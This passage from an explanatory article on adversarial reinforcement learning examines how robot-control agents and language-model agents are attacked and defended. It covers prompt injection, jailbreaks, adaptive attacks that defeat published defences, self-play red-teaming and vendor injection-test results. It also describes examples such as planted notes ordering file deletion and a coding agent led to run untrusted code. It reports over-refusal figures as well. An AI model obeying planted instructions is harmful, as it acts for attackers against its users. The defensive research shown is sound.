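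The table does not show steady progress either. The best results on HalfCheetah in 2021 and 2026 are practically the same, and on Hopper the older one is higher. The older agents had the advantage of facing only hundreds of attackers, but their figures describe the median agent of 21 training runs, while Andam and colleagues report the agent that did best under attack. Andam and colleagues also use an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the test runs, so an attack that succeeds in one run out of five might barely affect their figures, though it would matter to anyone using the robot.

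### Tracking the possible true states

An agent can also try to work out where it really is. Suppose it moves along a corridor of numbered cells, and the attacker can shift its perceived position by at most one cell. If the agent perceives cell 5, it must be in 4, 5 or 6. After it moves one cell to the right, it must be in 5, 6 or 7. If it then perceives cell 7, only 6 and 7 remain possible.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) builds a defence on this idea. The agent's belief is a set of possible states without probabilities, so the agent can update it without assuming a strategy for the attacker. This avoids the circularity a defender faces when it tries to compute probabilities. The agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each of these states and picks the action with the highest worst-case value. For large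 problems, however, a neural network has to approximate the set, and the approximation may leave out the true state.

Pessimism at each step does not guarantee that the whole strategy is safe. In the three-state example, staying and moving on both have a lowest value of 99 if the action values are those for an agent that is not under attack, because these values are calculated as if the agent will see its true state from the next step on. If the agent always breaks the tie by staying, it earns nothing from state 1. Sun and Zheng also use the pessimistic rule in training, so that the values account for later attacks, but this kind of training is not guaranteed to converge.

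Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested which part of the defence makes it effective. In one of their tasks, an agent moves in steps of 0.5 around a square of side 5, and the attacker can shift each coordinate of its perceived position by up to 0.25. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs.

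| Agent | No attack | Attack by search | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1 | −20.8 | −18.1 |
| Trained with pessimistic actions, then deployed without pessimism | 4.6 | −16.1 | −14.1 |
| Pessimistic, tracking possible states | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Pessimistic, using only the current observation | −0.6 | −26.0 | −28.2 |

Most of the protection comes from acting pessimistically, provided the agent also uses its history. In a further five-run test, pessimism in the training updates had no measurable benefit. The agent in these experiments knew exactly how its actions would move it, but a deployed agent may not know this.

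The defence did much worse on a coarser grid of 5 × 5 cells, where the attacker could shift the perceived position by one cell. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and runs were stopped after 1,000 steps. Without an attack, an ordinary agent scored about 7, while the pessimistic agent averaged −687. In about 70 per cent of its unattacked runs, the pessimistic agent wandered until time ran out because it could not rule out being next to a bomb. Under the worst condition in each training run, it averaged −744, compared with −969 for the ordinary agent.

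In 268 of the 500 training runs, the pessimistic agent did worst when nobody attacked it. Truthful observations left it with an average of 3.6 possible cells, compared with 2.5 for attacked observations, probably because a false position is more likely to conflict with what the agent already knows. The game always allows the attacker to tell the truth, so a guarantee must also cover that case.

Sun and Zheng had left open how an attacker might exploit the agent's belief. Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers that could see this belief, as the attacker in a one-sided game can. On the coarse grid, these attackers lowered the pessimistic agent's average reward from −159 to −435. Tests with less-informed attackers had greatly overstated how well the defence worked.

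In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, one type of learned attacker never ended a run early during training against four of the five pessimistic agents, so its failure was not counted as evidence of robustness. Against a simpler attack that tried 32 random changes at each step, the pessimistic agents averaged 459 steps and the ordinary agents averaged 300.

### Errors that change slowly

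So far, the attacker could choose a new error at each step, regardless of the last one. Real errors often persist. For instance, a satellite receiver's estimated position may drift slowly away from the true one. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers whose successive changes must stay close to each other.

Any guarantee against unrestricted changes also holds against these weaker attackers, but a defence designed specifically for such attackers can be less cautious because the current error limits the next one. Liang and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game with partial observation and look for an approximate equilibrium. They build populations of agents and attackers by repeatedly training new responses to the existing opponents. In simulated control tasks, their agents withstood both linked and independent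 changes better than earlier methods.

### Real sensors and real attackers

All of these defences depend on a limit on what the attacker can do. Suppose the agent in the corridor assumes errors of at most one cell, but the attacker can shift its perceived position by two. If the agent is in cell 4 and perceives cell 6, it concludes that it is in cell 5, 6 or 7, so its worst-case calculation leaves out the cell it is actually in.

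Allowing only small changes to each number or pixel makes the mathematics easier, but an attacker who controls a sensor or its connection has no obvious reason to respect that limit. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* presents attacks that use an image-generating model. Venkatesh and colleagues exclude such attacks from their tests because the attacks can change the meaning of what the agent sees and exceed the permitted limit.

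All the comparisons of defences above were done in simulation. Zhang and colleagues mention real-world experiments by Gu and colleagues in 2019, but the adversary there acted on the environment, not the agent's observations. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) proposes in-flight safety checks for small drones that must keep apart while satellite navigation is degraded. Such checks can supplement or replace robust training.

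A defender can also tighten the limit on the attacker. McMahan and colleagues point out that even an optimal defence may be useless against too powerful an attacker, and recommend better detection to restrict what the attacker can do unnoticed. Their grid agent stayed safe because most of the grid was monitored.

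## What do these results say about language-model agents under attack?

A language-model agent reads text and acts by writing text, including commands that send email, edit files or run programs. Anyone who can send it an email or edit a web page it visits can therefore choose part of what it observes. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions there to try to make the agent follow them instead of the user's. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes, as an example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without any action by the user.

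A *jailbreak* is a related attack in which the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. Much of the work on training language models through games concerns jailbreaks.

### Prompt injection as a game

The parts of a POSG correspond to the parts of the attack as follows:

- The state consists of the user's request, everything the agent could read, and who wrote each piece of it.
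- The agent observes the request, the web pages and files it opens, and the results of its commands. It often cannot observe who wrote them.
- The agent's actions are its replies and commands, and the attacker's actions are the texts it plants.
- The agent gains by completing the user's task and loses by carrying out the attacker's goal.

The attacker usually sees little of what the agent does, so treating the game as one-sided is a worst-case assumption.

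Prompt injection differs from the attacks on simulated robots because the agent reads the page correctly but can't observe whether the user would want it to follow the planted text. In one test from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a planted note stated that company policy required the agent to delete a certain file whenever it rescheduled a meeting, and some real notes contain similar instructions.

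Suppose attackers write 1 per cent of notes, and one honest note in 1,000 contains a deletion request. If a tenth of the attackers' notes contain such a request, a note with one has about a 50 per cent chance of being hostile. If nine tenths of them do, the chance is about 90 per cent. If attackers request deletions as rarely as honest writers do, the chance is 1 per cent. The agent's belief therefore depends on the attacker's strategy, as in the two-server game, and an attacker who knows which requests look suspicious can avoid them.

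If the agent's strategy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process. *Learning to Inject* (2026) models this process as writing text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state consists of the attacker's goal, the user's task and the text so far, and each action adds a token. The attacker tests the finished text on the agent and receives a score between 0 and 1 for whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. A second score can record whether the agent also completed the user's task. The attacker can learn from these scores without seeing inside the agent.

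### Where the model fits badly

If the length of texts and the number of steps are limited, the game is finite and has a value. But 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁰⁰ different texts, which is too many for any exact solver. According to Nasr and colleagues' figures, a standard automated attack makes 256,000 queries to the model to look for one good string of 20 tokens. The small error limit that made it possible to certify some actions of Atari agents also has no useful equivalent for text, because a slight change in wording can change a model's behaviour completely.

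The payoffs are also hard to measure. No formula can determine whether an answer is harmful, so researchers normally use another language model as a judge, and an attacker may find answers that the judge scores wrongly. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. The earlier bound on reward errors helps only if the judge's scores are nearly correct for every text.

The interests of the attacker and the agent are not exactly opposed. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that this is inherent in safety training. A thief who wants a password gains nothing when an agent refuses to summarise a harmless page, although the user loses. A zero-sum model with the user's payoffs counts that loss as the attacker's gain, so it prepares the agent for an attacker who also benefits from provoking refusals.

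Finally, a released agent usually keeps the same strategy until its next update, so attackers can practise on it, as they did on KataGo.

### Training one model to play both sides

*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) trained an attacking model and a defending model in turn. The defender gave fewer harmful answers than a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method. At first, the attacker tended to settle on a single type of highly toxic prompt, so the defender learned little from it. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for variety.

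Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model for both roles in a method called Self-RedTeam. A round goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request as innocent and to make a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The defender sees the rewritten request and answers it. Each player can reason in private before writing.
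3. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model from both players' rewards.

The defender gains or loses one amount according to whether its answer is harmful, and another according to whether it was right to refuse. The attacker receives the opposite. If harm has a weight of 2 and refusal a weight of 1, the defender's payoffs are:

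| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses** | 3 | 1 |
| **Gives a harmless answer** | 1 | 3 |
| **Gives a harmful answer** | −3 | −1 |

Because some requests are harmless, the defender can't get the highest payoff by refusing everything. Small rewards outside the zero-sum part of the game keep both players to the required format and discourage the attacker from changing a harmless request into a harmful one.

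### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender in equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt. In their simplified payoffs, the defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and between 0 and 1 for any other safe answer.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt unsafely. An attacker who always sent this prompt would give the defender a payoff of −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1. But a defender who refused everything would get at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which is impossible in equilibrium.

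The argument relies on only two facts about the payoffs: unsafe answers are always worth less than 0, and refusals are always worth at least 0. Both are true in the table, and both are true in the training game whenever harm has a greater weight than refusal. With equal weights, a harmful answer to a harmless request would be worth 0, the same as a refusal, so the proof would no longer rule it out.

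The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. For a randomising defender, equilibrium guarantees only that the *expected* payoff is at least 0 on every prompt. Suppose the attacker's best prompt gives the defender an expected payoff of exactly 0. On some other prompt, the defender could give an unsafe answer half the time and a perfect answer half the time, which also averages 0. The attacker would gain nothing by switching to that prompt, so the players would still be in equilibrium. Making an unsafe answer worth −99 instead of −1 would lower the largest possible share of unsafe answers from one half to one in 100.

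A larger gap is that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues state. The equilibrium defender has to be safe even on prompts that its opponent never sends, but training rewards the defender only for its answers to prompts that come up. The judge also determines what counts as safe, so even an exact equilibrium could include harmful answers that the judge misses.

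### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, starting from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. Each experiment took about two to four hours on four graphics processors. The main comparison was with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model. For both trained versions, the training also included ordinary conversation.

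| | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench (disguised requests) | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play helped most on WildJailbreak, the data set that also supplied the training requests. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice, self-play did no better than training on fixed attacks. It also made the model slightly more likely to refuse disguised but harmless requests.

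Refusals can reduce a model's usefulness much more than this. Another defence, LLM-LAT, almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but on one test the model went from answering 92.4 per cent of harmless requests to answering 0.4 per cent.

Self-play, in which the defender changes too, produced a better attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent.

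By the end of training, almost all of the defender's answers to its own attacker were harmless. Liu and colleagues also tested it against three other attack programs. PAIR refines a prompt over several attempts, AutoDAN optimises one automatically, and X-Teaming plans a multi-turn conversation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after self-play.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
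|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Self-play lowered every attack success rate, but X-Teaming still succeeded at least 62 per cent of the time. This may be because the training game consists of one prompt and one answer, so the attacker cannot lead the model astray gradually. It may also be because X-Teaming uses a stronger model to plan its attacks. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

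### From chatbots to agents

Self-RedTeam trains a model to handle harmful requests, not to recognise instructions planted in a file. Google's *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) addresses this second problem, known as prompt injection. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses population-based training, in which the agent trains against many opponents instead of only the latest one. Tseng and colleagues suggested the same approach for KataGo.

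*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* instead trains the attacker and defender together as separate models, each with its own reward. The attacker does not necessarily gain when the defender loses, so the zero-sum guarantee no longer applies. Two methods from 2026 train defenders against injections that adapt to the defender. *CoER* develops the attacks and the defence together, and *AdvSim2Real* trains web agents inside a model of the web.

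### When the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to the defence, whereas developers have often tested defences on a fixed list of known attacks. Their automated attackers propose a text, measure how well it works against the defended model, and use the score to find a better one. One version trains the attacker by reinforcement learning. Another keeps the most successful texts and asks a language model to vary them. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

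| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the outside text | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | use a separate detector to flag attacks | over 90% |
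| PIGuard | also uses a detector | 71% |
| MELON | compares the agent's commands with those from a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the first two defences and 2 per cent against Meta SecAlign. Defences against jailbreaks did no better. Attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model further.

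These rates measure approximate exploitability. If the agent loses 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, the value of the game is 0, because an agent that never acts on outside text loses nothing. The exploitability of a defence is therefore at least the success rate of any attack on it. For Meta SecAlign, this means at least 0.96, though the attack success rate on the fixed test was only 0.02. If the payoff also counts useful work, an agent that ignores outside text also incurs losses, and the exploitability may be lower.

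The figures are lower bounds. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

MELON also shows the weakness of relying on secrecy. The defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent issues the same command in both runs, the command probably came from the outside text. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that apply only in the first run. Publishing an equilibrium strategy does the defender no harm, but publishing how MELON works raised the attacker's success rate from 76 to 95 per cent.

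Nasr and colleagues gave some attackers more help than a real attacker would normally have, such as a detector's confidence score after every attempt. They also tested different defences in different ways, so the attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences. Their results still support training against an attacker that keeps adapting. They point out that in image recognition, training has produced meaningful robustness only when it included a continuing search for new attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack covered by that search.

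### Released agents in 2026

Developers now publish the results of prompt-injection tests, which can vary greatly with the number of attempts an attacker gets. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With up to 200 attempts, the attacker's success rate rose to 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards.

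If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 86 per cent of the time, and almost certainly in 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, which suggests that some situations are easy to attack while others withstand many attempts. The average doesn't show this difference, but an attacker can look for the easy situations.

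Later models resisted attacks better in coding tests. Digital Applied (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the success rate of adaptive attacks as 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 0.41 per cent against Claude Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk depends on what these percentages count. If 0.41 per cent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed 56 per cent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeds, an attacker almost always fails.

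Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is dated September 1.

An independent test of Fable 5 shows that an attack can work even when the average attack success rate is low. veganmosfet (2026), in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a software project that contained only a simple description. The attack could lead the agent to run untrusted code without asking the user. Over ten runs, the agent twice inspected the code carefully and refused to run it, and safety classifiers reacted four times. The tester judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which had run the code more reliably. Ten runs of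 one carefully built attack do not give a general failure rate, but they show that a weakness exists.

OpenAI's results depend on where the attack comes from. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks in October 2026, but only 97.13 per cent of those arriving through outside content. The failure rate was almost 300 times as high for attacks through outside content, which matter most to an agent. GPT-5.6 had shown the same pattern, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

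If the 2.87 per cent failure rate applied independently to every hostile document, an agent would have about an even chance of failing at least once after reading 24 of them. An attacker who practises on the model may also succeed much more often than the attacks in the test did.

The only result here for a Google model is an older one from 2025, when Nasr and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Google's Model Armor detector and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The developers' tests use different tasks, attacks and budgets, so their percentages do not show which company's agents are safest.

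### Limiting what the agent can do

Training is meant to make the agent choose well after it has read hostile text. Another approach is to remove the dangerous choices. One model could set the plan using only the user's request, while a second processes the outside text but cannot issue commands. Ordinary software would enforce this division, so an attacker could not remove it by manipulating either model. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of solution in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

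Removing actions never helps an optimal defender, but real agents make mistakes, and a restriction that rules out the worst mistakes can raise the payoff they guarantee. The simulated runner benefited in a similar way from not being able to see its adversary.

The restriction also costs something, because some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. Let every completed task be worth 1, let a successful attack cost 10, and assume that the restriction stops the attack but also prevents a fifth of the tasks. The restricted agent then earns 0.8 per task on average. If a share h of tasks involves hostile text and the attack succeeds with probability q, an unrestricted agent earns

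1 − 10hq

provided that the attack does not also stop it from completing the task. The restriction is worthwhile if hq is greater than 0.02. With q at 96 per cent, the rate against Meta SecAlign, this is the case as soon as about 2 per cent of tasks involve hostile text. With q at 2.87 per cent, it is the case only above about 70 per cent. A designer who uses a success rate from fixed attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent needs no restrictions.

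The results for Opus 4.6 fit this reasoning, since the model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a whole computer. The two settings also differ in what the agent reads and which attacks suit them, so permissions may explain only part of the difference.

A restriction protects only against the actions it covers. If the software forbids an agent to send email but lets it open any web address, an attacker may be able to make the agent leak a secret by including it in the address. This is the same problem as the omitted third server. However, a designer can list an agent's permitted commands far more easily than all the texts that might mislead it.

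Even a complete restriction leaves the agent's answers open to attack. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, a model was supposed to judge the sentiment of a message, but planted text made it classify the message as spam or not spam instead. The attack needed no dangerous command, because the wrong answer was the attacker's goal. Preventing such an attack still depends on how well the model resists hostile text.
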